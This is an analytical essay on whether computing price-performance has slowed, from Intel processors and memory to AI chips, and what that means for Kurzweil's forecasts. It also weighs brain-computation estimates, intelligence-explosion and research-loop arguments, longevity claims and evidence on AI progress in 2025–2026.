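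Flamm did find a slowdown, using chips' technical features and a larger set of Intel's prices. In his index, prices fell by 50 percent a year from the end of 2001 to early 2004, but by only 3.5 percent a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. He objects that leaving out a chip's features distorts the result, because they affect its production cost as well as its speed. He illustrated the problem with a simulated market in which the true quality-adjusted price fell by $10, while an estimate based on performance alone showed a fall of $75.

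He also cites a 2017 study in which Sawyer and So used technical features alongside the SPEC scores. The estimated price declines became much smaller, and statistical tests rejected the version without those features. Another problem with first-year prices is that Intel sells relatively few units of a chip in its first year.

Flamm then looked for the secret discounts. If Intel had begun discounting older chips without changing its list prices, shop prices should have started to diverge from list prices as chips aged. He tracked 163 processors in online shops from 2000 to 2010 and found no such change after 2006. This is good evidence for those years, but the data end just when list prices almost completely stopped changing and the two sides' estimates differed most.

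A much simpler calculation suggests that the truth lies in between. According to Byrne and colleagues, the average list price of newly introduced chips fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, and performance rose by 29 percent a year from 2004. The price of a unit of performance therefore changed by a factor of

0.89 / 1.29 ≈ 0.69

each year, a fall of 31 percent. With Flamm's slower performance gains of 17 to 25 percent, the fall is between 24 and 29 percent.

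Byrne and colleagues get a larger number because Intel charged so much for its fastest chips. In their estimates for 2006 to 2013, a chip with 10 percent more performance cost 22 to 31 percent more, so their index counts a small gain in speed as a large gain in quality. That is reasonable for measuring what buyers value, but Kurzweil's claim is about computations per dollar, so a 10 percent gain in performance should count as 10 percent.

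Flamm's figures, chained together from December 2001 to July 2014, show a 32-fold fall in price, or a halving every two and a half years, which is faster than in the index's worst years. His argument that the decline slowed is convincing, but the near-standstill after 2010 may be due as much to weak competition as to slower technical progress. AMD had fallen behind by then, and Intel was deliberately raising its profit margins. Either cause would hurt buyers, but only a lack of technical progress would count against Moore's Law.

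Intel's own figures for cost per transistor conflict. In 2012 the company told investors that the cost had fallen by around 30 percent a year in the mid-2000s, but in 2015 it reported declines of only 12 to 18 percent a year for the same period, probably because it had changed how it measured density. The government stopped publishing the official index in 2015 over confidentiality concerns, so it doesn't cover later years.

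Memory chips give better evidence of price trends, since many companies sell nearly identical products. Flamm reports that the price of working memory fell by 46 percent a year in the late 1990s. From 2011 to 2016, Korean prices, which cover most of the world's supply, were roughly flat. Flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off, still got cheaper, but at less than half its earlier pace. Memory prices stopped falling quickly at about the same time as processor prices in Flamm's index.

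### What a dollar buys in AI chips

AI chips have improved faster than ordinary processors. The research group Epoch AI divided the computing power of all the major AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year after inflation, which means it doubled every 1.7 years. The 90 percent confidence interval is 36 to 66 percent a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of 2.3 to 1.4 years.

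Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison gives the same average, a doubling every 1.7 years. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold in nine years.

Lower precision is one of two sources of improvement in AI chips that can run out. AI models can often work with shorter, less exact numbers, and a chip can do about twice as many operations when each number has half as many bits. Epoch AI largely removes this gain by multiplying the number of operations by the bits per number, so switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers does not by itself count as an improvement.

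Counting operations without regard to precision makes progress look much faster. If the work moved from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers between the P100 and the GB300, the 37-fold gain becomes roughly 150-fold, and the doubling time drops to 15 months. The shorter numbers contribute growth of about 17 percent a year. That contribution cannot last long, because going from four bits to one would provide only one more fourfold gain.

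The second source is specialised circuits. Tensor cores, for example, do little except multiply grids of numbers, which is most of the work in running an AI model. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, puts the growth in 16-bit performance per chip at 36 percent a year and counts gains from tensor cores and AI number formats as additional. At that rate a chip improves 16-fold in nine years. The GB300 improved on the P100 by about 200-fold, so the other factor of 13, or about 32 percent a year, would have to come from specialised circuits, larger packages and everything else. This division is rough because Rahman's figure is a trend across many chips. Another Epoch AI page puts raw growth at only 20 percent a year, in which case even more of the improvement would have to come from specialisation.

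| Measure, for AI chips | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Raw operations per second, lower estimate | 20% | 3.8 years |
| 16-bit operations per second | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Extra from 4-bit numbers, spread over nine years | 17% | 4.5 years |
| Performance per dollar, to 2023 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Performance per dollar, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Energy efficiency, to 2023 | 26% | 3.0 years |
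| Energy efficiency, leading chips | 40% | 2.0 years |

The figures up to 2023 come from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives roughly the same rate in 2026. That rate is faster than the one for the years up to 2023, probably because it counts tensor cores.

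Specialisation has a limit too. Once most of a chip's arithmetic circuits are built to multiply grids of numbers, few are left to convert. This specialisation also doesn't help programs that mostly do other work, such as spreadsheets and web browsers.

Epoch AI's price-performance figure is based on manufacturers' peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach, and on the price of the chip without the rest of the computer. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay to have them made, so they look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. But peak speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as computing, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

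Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the total AI computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, less than half of that growth comes from cheaper computation, and the rest comes from higher spending.

AI chips pass the price-performance test so far. Their price-performance doubles about every 20 months, and the test defines a slowdown as a doubling time above 32 months. However, the test requires ten years of data, and the data for AI chips cover only three.

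### Kurzweil's yearly doubling

Kurzweil reported in 2001 that computing power per dollar was doubling every year. If that had continued, a dollar would buy 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times as much computation in 2026 as in 2000. His printed formula gives a similar gain of 44 million times.

None of the measured rates is that fast. Each rate in the table covers only some of these 26 years, so the third column shows what would have happened if that rate had held throughout.

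| Measured rate | Doubling time | Gain over 26 years | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's yearly doubling | 1 year | 67 million | none |
| Intel processors, index based on SPEC scores | 1.2 years | 3.5 million | 19-fold |
| Kurzweil's 2024 figures | 16 months | 740,000 | 90-fold |
| AI chips, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 40,000 | 1,700-fold |
| AI chips, to 2023 | 2.1 years | 5,300 | 13,000-fold |
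| Intel processors, index based on technical features | 2.5 years | 1,350 | 50,000-fold |

The smallest shortfall comes from the index that treats a small increase in speed as a large increase in quality. For computations per dollar, Kurzweil's own 2024 figures are the most favourable in the table, and they leave him short by a factor of 90. At a doubling every 16 months, closing that gap would take almost nine years.

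Comparing his formula directly with the price of AI chips avoids extrapolating a rate beyond the years it covers. The formula predicts about 110 quadrillion calculations per second for $1,000 at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 of AI chips then provided about 44 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, or 350 trillion on 4-bit ones. The prediction is therefore 300 to 2,500 times too high, depending on the precision, though adjusting for inflation since 2001 would roughly halve those factors.

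The doubling time has not been shrinking either. Epoch AI's estimate for the years since 2023 is 20 months, longer than Kurzweil's 16, and its confidence interval excludes a doubling time of one year. Performance per dollar did roughly double in a year after mid-2024, which could support Kurzweil's view, but this followed more than a year of almost no progress.

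## The argument that computing growth alone would be enough

Kurzweil's yearly doubling has not held, but even doubling every 16 months multiplies computing power about 33,000-fold in 20 years. Some transhumanists have argued that growth on this scale would bring superhuman minds and much longer lives more or less by itself. One version, the brain-capacity argument, is that machine intelligence will follow once hardware can do as much computation as a human brain. The other, the research-loop argument, is that machines able to do research will design faster chips, run on them, and design the next ones sooner.

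### How much computation a brain does

Hans Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold in about 25 years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s he estimated it at 10¹² operations per second by comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits. Colleagues found this horribly pessimistic, since their computers performed only about a million per second. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought those computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

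Moravec's later estimates start from the retina, because robot vision programs already did some of the same work. In his 1998 paper, Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The retina is then worth

100 × 10⁶ × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so scaling up by volume gives 10¹⁴. In the 1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³. He checked the newer result against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's chess hardware had about a thirtieth of the power he attributed to a brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain to chess. This check is weak because nobody had independently measured the fraction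 of his brain that Kasparov used.

In a dialogue with the transhumanist philosopher Max More, Kurzweil multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (More and Kurzweil, 2002, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*).

The most careful estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) relies mainly on counting the signals that neurons send each other. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and he thinks a typical neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals therefore cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

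Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. Much of the difference between his estimate and Kurzweil's comes from Kurzweil's assumption that every connection calculates 200 times a second.

The retina gives some reason to think these numbers are too low. Besides detecting edges and motion, it performs other tasks, such as anticipating movement and adapting to changes in light. Carlsmith estimates that neural networks trained to predict its output would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second to cover a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling those networks up to a whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ operations per second. He treats this as weak evidence, because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

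A brain runs on about 20 watts, so by Landauer's limit it can physically erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Carlsmith estimates a less than 10 percent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations per second.

The speed of a single current AI chip falls within Carlsmith's main range. Nvidia's specifications for a data centre of 40,000 Rubin chips work out to 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip on 16-bit numbers and 5 × 10¹⁶ on 4-bit numbers.

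| Estimate for one brain | Operations per second | Brains per Rubin chip, 16-bit | Brains per Rubin chip, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 40 | 500 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10¹⁵ | 4 | 50 |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Carlsmith, top of main range | 10¹⁷ | 0.04 | 0.5 |

Memory is further behind. Moravec assumed one byte per synapse, or about 100 terabytes for a brain. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* lists 288 gigabytes of memory for a Rubin chip, so storing 100 terabytes would take about 350 chips, or nearly five full racks.

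### What brain-scale hardware brought

Supercomputers reached this range long before single chips did. Elhefnawy (2022) points out that Fujitsu's K computer performed 10¹⁶ operations per second in November 2011, and that dozens of machines were faster by 2021. The K computer's speed was 100 times Moravec's estimate for a brain and ten times Carlsmith's central estimate. It ran scientific calculations and showed no sign of general intelligence.

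Moravec anticipated this in 1998, when he wrote that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person, and that human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. He expected them to reach that price in the 2020s. His estimate of 100 trillion operations per second lies between what $1,000 of AI chips provided on 32-bit and on 4-bit numbers at the end of 2025, so his hardware forecast was very good. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second by about 2023, which is 57 times what it bought at the end of 2025, even on 4-bit numbers. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled every 20 months, it would reach his figure in about 2035.

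Moravec also argued that AI improves at the same pace as the hardware available to its researchers. In his examples, a computer doing a million instructions per second could follow a white line, and one doing 100 million could follow a road. Programs that read printed text improved similarly, as engineers let them learn from examples instead of designing the letter-shape detectors by hand. AI has since become far more capable as researchers have used more computing power, so he was right about the general direction.

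A chip as fast as a brain still needs software. Carlsmith stresses that creating a system is a separate problem from running it, and that training a system means running it many times. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing about five million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day nearly 1,400 years.

If anyone knew how to make a machine learn as efficiently as a person, hardware would barely be a constraint. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so by Carlsmith's central estimate, a 30-year-old's brain has performed roughly 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's 40,000 Rubin chips could perform that many in under two hours at their peak 16-bit speed.

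In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil says that observers generally accept the hardware forecast but that the software is "more controversial". He proposed to develop it by copying the brain's methods. He told More in 2002 that scientists had modelled at least two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he thought it conservative to expect them to finish by 2029. In 2020, Carlsmith reported that scientists could not reliably measure how even a single neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving normally.

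Kurzweil also estimated that programmers' productivity doubled every six years. At that rate it would grow 16-fold from 2002 to 2026, while hardware that doubled every year would improve almost 17 million-fold. Despite this, AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* concludes that he based his 2045 date for the Singularity largely on hardware.

Training has turned out to be a better solution to the software problem than copying the brain. It uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write, so more hardware helps. This supports a weaker form of the brain-capacity argument, in which cheap computing makes machine intelligence much easier to develop. People still have to invent the training methods and supply the data.

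### Machines that speed up their own hardware

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the research-loop argument in a 1990s essay, "Staring into the Singularity". Papworth, in *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes its opening. Computing speed doubles every two years of work. Suppose AIs as capable as people take over the work, and run on the chips they design. After two years their speed doubles, so they get through the next two years' work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months. The total time is

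2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which point speed would be infinite. Yudkowsky put in the computing speeds of the time and an estimate for the brain, and the date came out as 2021.

He later distinguished this loop from what already happens at chip companies. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) asks what would happen if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, or received sealed ones from ten years in the future. He guessed that a doubling that normally took 18 months would take 19 with the old computers and 17 with the future ones. One reader objected that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on a 1998 machine. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and pay a little more.

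If his guess is right, it undermines Kurzweil's claim that computing accelerates because engineers use computers to design computers. Engineers who run on the chips are in a different position, because a chip twice as fast doubles the speed of all their thinking. Let y be the total working time the researchers have experienced and s their speed. With Moore's Law written as s = e^y, the equation is

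dy/dt = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t),

which becomes infinite at time C. With a doubling for every two years of experienced work, that happens after 2.9 calendar years. This is sooner than four because the researchers benefit from each small improvement immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling.

Moravec had reached the same equation in 1999 by different reasoning. He told Kurzweil that inventions multiply each other's effects. If one halves the computation a task needs and another doubles the number of switches on a chip, together they give a fourfold gain. Computing power would then grow exponentially with knowledge, instead of in proportion to it as Kurzweil assumed. The two agreed that Moravec's assumption was too optimistic and Kurzweil's too pessimistic. They also found that growth is exponential if computing power is proportional to knowledge, but reaches infinity in a finite time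 if computing power is proportional to knowledge squared. Any exponent above one gives that result, and nobody has measured the exponent.

### When part of the work is physical

Yudkowsky's sum assumes that everything speeds up, including construction, manufacturing and testing. If one of the two years is instead spent on physical work that takes just as long however fast the researchers think, the nth doubling takes 1 + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ years.

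| Doubling | All work speeds up | One year of physical work |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| 3rd | 0.5 years | 1.25 years |
| 4th | 0.25 years | 1.125 years |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 1.002 years |
| Total for ten doublings | 4 years | 12 years |

The doubling time never falls below one year. Growth ends up twice as fast as it began, which is how fast Kurzweil thought computing was already growing in 2001, and nothing ever becomes infinite. Amdahl's law applies again, this time to research instead of a computer program.

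The result depends heavily on how much of the work is physical. If the physical work takes only a tenth of the two years, the doubling time can fall to about ten weeks, and computing could eventually grow 32-fold a year. In his 2008 version, Yudkowsky deals with the problem by assuming that robots speed up along with the chips. That is reasonable for carrying parts around a factory, but less so for chemical processes that take a fixed time.

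Stagnation would matter less to fast minds if all their work sped up. Yudkowsky imagined Moore's Law stalling for ten years until researchers found a breakthrough. Researchers running 64 times as fast would do those ten years of work in about eight weeks.

### The exchange with Robin Hanson

Robin Hanson criticised "Staring into the Singularity" in September 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, where many early transhumanists debated. He asked whose computing power was supposed to set the doubling time. He argued that it could not be humanity's as a whole, because the population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the pace of hardware. Nor did it seem to be the computing power of hardware designers, whose number had grown enormously without a proportional fall in doubling times. He doubted that hiring twice as many designers the next year would halve the doubling time, and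 asked whether anyone had figures.

Bloom and colleagues later found an 18-fold rise in the number of chip researchers, which shows that Hanson was right about the past. But the rise slows the research loop only slightly, because each doubling took only about 15 percent more research than the one before. If the researchers run on chips, each doubling of speed also doubles the research they do. The pace of improvement then rises by a factor of 2 / 1.15 ≈ 1.74 with every doubling, and the doubling times are 2 years, 1.15 years, 0.66 years and so on. They add up to 4.7 years, compared with four if every doubling took the same amount of research.

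The loop fails with the figure for the whole economy, where each doubling takes eight or nine times as much research as the last. Each doubling would then take more than four times as long as the one before. Chips are therefore an unusually favourable case for an explosion, but the calculation is too optimistic about them, because the industry's research spending also pays for laboratories and test wafers, which faster thinking would not speed up by the same factor.

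In his reply, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario was not plausible as it stood. He had meant it to illustrate feedback, and he said that nothing justified assuming the doubling would continue forever. He still regarded it as a "least-case argument", because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and minds that were smarter as well as faster. Hanson (1998) replied that the scenario might be far too optimistic in other respects, so Yudkowsky had to answer the criticisms before he could call it a lower bound. Hanson had the stronger argument here, because leaving out some sources of progress does not make a forecast cautious if the forecast also leaves out the delays.

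In the same reply, Yudkowsky wrote that with a brain's worth of computing power and a Manhattan Project, he could build a superhuman researcher within five years. He never had a project on that scale, so this claim remains untested, but the 2021 date was wrong.

### Three schools, and why one does not need Moore's Law

Yudkowsky (2007) complained that writers were mixing up three separate ideas about the Singularity. Each has a modest core claim and a stronger one.

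| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when AI will arrive |
| Event horizon (Vernor Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything that happens after that |
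| Intelligence explosion (I. J. Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it hits physical limits |

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's Law to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, assumes both that the future is predictable and that much smarter engineers would improve chips at the same pace as before.

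An intelligence explosion does not need Moore's Law, because an AI could use its intelligence to rewrite its own software and think better on the chips it already has. By 2008 Yudkowsky was calling Moore's Law "a red herring" and saying that he was agnostic about how long it would last. The slowdown in transistor density growth is therefore strong evidence against accelerating change as Kurzweil describes it, but hardly any evidence against an intelligence explosion. Decades more of Moore's Law would not show that an explosion was coming either, since that depends mainly on how much each improvement in intelligence helps with the next.

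### Software that wastes the hardware

Vinge (2005), the mathematician and novelist who popularised the term "Singularity", also described how it might fail to happen. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* suggests that the maximum effectiveness of software may grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount of effectiveness, as in Claasen's law. Large software projects would fail, demand for hardware would fall behind Moore's Law, and software would be too poor to support radical hardware research. Civilisation would end up maintaining layers of old programs built up over thousands of years.

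This would stop the research loop, which needs about 15 percent more research for each doubling of density. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount to what AI researchers can do, that amount will eventually be less than 15 percent of the total, and progress will slow from then on.

Some of the symptoms Vinge described did appear. By 2016, people were keeping their PCs longer, as one would expect if faster chips no longer made software much more useful. AI then reversed the trend in demand. Strong demand does not rule out a logarithmic relationship, because buyers could in principle be paying for smaller and smaller gains. But the collapse in demand he described has not happened.

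### A surge instead of an explosion

More also expected a transition, but he thought it would be a surge, with people becoming posthuman in stages and at different times. His best guess was around the middle of the century, no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100. A surge does not require infinite growth. A post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, makes a similar point with a savings account that pays 1 percent interest. The balance grows exponentially, but its owner never experiences a "wealth explosion".

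More expected delay partly because of his work advising companies. He had watched projects to install customer-management software fail because companies did not change how their staff worked, even though the software was fine. Electricity and the telephone had also taken decades to spread. Programming tools were improving slowly, and he expected the slower parts of technology to hold back the faster ones. The calculation with a year of physical work shows how strong that effect can be.

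Kurzweil answered that people were adopting new technologies faster and faster, and that two world wars and the Great Depression had not slowed the underlying trends. He also noted that More's best guess was only about five years later than his own date of 2045. More admitted that he could not put his delays into a model and that they might be two years or 20. His objection is therefore more about how fast a transition happens than whether it happens. It is also weaker against AI than against earlier technologies, because an AI that improves itself does not have to wait for customers to reorganise, though it would still have to wait for factories.

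### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects, on the evidence so far, even a delayed intelligence explosion, in which AI would improve itself at an accelerating rate until it was far more intelligent than people. He argues that this is an extraordinary claim and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He objects that new ideas are getting harder to find, that bottlenecks can hold up a whole process, that hardware has physical limits, and that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

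Thorstad's most important objection is to the assumption, in the philosopher David Chalmers's defence of the hypothesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10 percent improvement always allows another 10 percent, growth never ends. But if each gain is a tenth smaller than the last (10 percent, then 9, then 8.1), even infinitely many improvements would make the machine only about 2.7 times as intelligent as it was at the start. Both patterns begin with the same 10 percent gain, so early success would not show which one was true.

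Defenders of the hypothesis can answer some of these objections. Rising difficulty does not by itself stop the loop for chips, as the 4.7-year sum shows. Physical limits may be far above human intelligence, and progress in chess looks slow or fast depending on the scale. A loop that stopped after making machines 100 times as capable as people would fall short of the most dramatic forecasts but would still transform the world. These replies do not answer Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof, because the forecasts depend on gains in intelligence being proportional, and nobody has shown that they are.

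### Longer lives

A transhumanist transition also involves longer lives. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports Kurzweil's claim at the 2024 South by Southwest festival that people who look after themselves will reach "longevity escape velocity" by 2029. From then on, medicine would add at least a year to their life expectancy for every year that passed.

That target is demanding because an adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years of age. To keep a person's risk from rising, medicine would have to reduce death rates at every age by 1 − 2^(−1/8), or about 8 percent, every year. A treatment that permanently cut the risk of death by a fifth would offset about 2.6 years of ageing, so researchers would need another equally effective treatment within that time.

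Testing even one such treatment takes time that computers cannot eliminate. About 2 percent of 70-year-olds die each year. Suppose a drug cuts that rate by a fifth. By a standard formula, a trial with two equal groups needs about 630 deaths to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. That takes seven years with 5,000 participants and less than two with 20,000, though the larger trial would cost perhaps four times as much per year. Blood tests that reliably predicted lifespan would shorten the wait, but researchers would first have to follow people for years to find out whether the tests worked.

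Drug discovery is a test of whether computing speeds up medicine. Jack Scannell and colleagues reported in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. Between 1971 and 2010, doubling every two years would have multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about 740,000, while halving every nine years would have cut the number of drugs per dollar to about a twentieth.

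Computers did not cause the decline, and it might have been worse without them. Scannell's group gave other reasons for it: a new drug has to be better than the good, cheap drugs that already exist, regulators have become more cautious, and companies had put too much faith in screening huge numbers of molecules. But the figures show that an enormous increase in computing power was not enough to make drug discovery more productive.

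In a 2020 follow-up, Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues found that productivity had begun to recover around 2010, and attributed much of the recovery to better information about which molecules to pursue. American regulators approved 50 new drugs in 2024, compared with 21 in 2010, although research spending also rose. The recovery suggests that AI could help most by predicting which drugs will succeed. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved, so perfect predictions could raise output tenfold without making any trial shorter. Those predictions would require data from experiments on cells, animals and people, as well as computing power.

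### Uploaded minds

Uploading means scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run it as software. Enough computing power for this may already exist. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that simulating the brain's network of firing neurons would take 10¹⁸ operations per second. About 250 Rubin chips together can do that many on 16-bit numbers, though more detailed simulations would need far more computing power.

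The scan is much further away. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 700,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines how each neuron responds to its inputs, and biologists would have to measure that in living tissue. Faster computers can help them reconstruct the wiring from microscope images, but they would still have to preserve, slice and image the brain first.

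## What the AI progress of 2025 and 2026 shows

By 2026, AI companies were using AI systems for part of their own research, so some steps of the research-loop argument can now be checked against data. AI models improved very quickly in 2025 and 2026. Cheaper computation helped, but extra spending and better algorithms contributed more.

### Chips, money and longer runs

Developers train an AI model by running it on huge amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. Developers can achieve that growth by getting computation more cheaply, by spending more, or by using more of their chips in a single training run and running them for longer.

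Epoch AI's sales figures supply the first two factors. Performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the total computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Spending therefore accounts for a factor of 2.5 / 1.49, or about 1.68. If training computation grows 4.5-fold, that leaves 4.5 / 2.5 = 1.8 for longer and more concentrated runs:

1.49 × 1.68 × 1.8 ≈ 4.5.

On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation accounts for a little over a quarter of the growth. This share is approximate because the training estimate is older than the sales figures, and many of the chips sold are used to serve customers rather than to train models.

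The other two factors, the length of training runs and spending, cannot keep growing like this for long. Outside estimates usually put the largest training runs at three to four months, according to the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). If a three-month run became 1.8 times as long every year, it would take more than two and a half years by the fourth year. If spending started at 2.5 percent of American GDP, Furman's figure for data centres, and grew by 68 percent a year, it would reach about a third of today's GDP in five years. If run length and spending both stopped growing, training computation would grow only as fast as price-performance, about 1.5-fold a year.

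Over a longer period, cheaper computation mattered more. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, estimated America's stock of computing power and found that almost all of its growth came from falling prices. But while computing resources doubled about every two years, the number of AI papers and patents doubled only every ten. Douglas and Verstyuk explain the difference with a standard economic formula,

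Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8,

where Y is research output, K is computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is everything else. They took the exponents from the accounts of research organisations, where about 80 percent of the value added goes on pay. With A and L fixed, doubling K raises output by only 15 percent, so output doubles after five doublings of K, which takes ten years.

Scores on standard AI tests rose faster, doubling every two and a half to three years on one index. One likely reason is that AI took a growing share of all computing. Nvidia's revenue was equivalent to 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 percent in 2022.

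The formula also shows why automated researchers would matter. If researchers were programs running on the chips, L could grow as fast as K, and output would then double every two years instead of every ten.

### The same result with less computation

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated how quickly this is happening from the prices of running open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many companies can offer the same model, so competition should keep its price fairly close to its cost. The group tracked how quickly the price of reaching a fixed score fell on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and removed the part of the decline due to better hardware.

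*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the remaining gain at 3.2-fold a year. Combined with Epoch AI's 1.49-fold gain in chips, that would cut the cost of reaching the same score about 4.8-fold each year, from $100 to about $21. Algorithms would account for three quarters of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. But the estimate comes from a small set of models over about a year and a half, and its 90 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8. At the bottom of that range, algorithms and chips would contribute about equally.

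Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, compares it with three estimates based on training:

| What researchers measured | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed GPQA score, 2024–2025 | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| Training computation for 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Training computation for recognising images | 2.5× | 1.4–8.0× |
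| Retrained language models, gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09× | not stated |

The last row comes from a second 2025 study by Gundlach's group. They retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the size of the largest training runs. The innovations they could account for made training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from innovations whose benefit grows with the amount of computation, and the rest contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

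Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with made-up numbers. A mixture-of-experts design, in which each input uses only part of the network, might save 10 percent in a small training run but quadruple the efficiency of a run 100,000 times as large. A researcher who tried it only on the small run would see little reason to keep it.

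Algorithmic progress therefore depends partly on hardware, and the simple split understates hardware's contribution. Many of the best ideas of the decade after 2012 would have been nearly useless if training runs had stayed at their 2012 size. Some of the "algorithmic" progress would stop if computing power stopped growing.

### Longer tasks

The clearest evidence that AI progress has sped up comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people took to do the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

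| Period or source | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR's November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | about 10-fold |

The first two figures come from Tadepalli's paper, and the third comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The doubling time has shrunk, so growth has been faster than exponential, which transistor counts have not shown since Moore's first forecast. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. That is a doubling every 4.2 months, although the change of tasks makes the comparison inexact.

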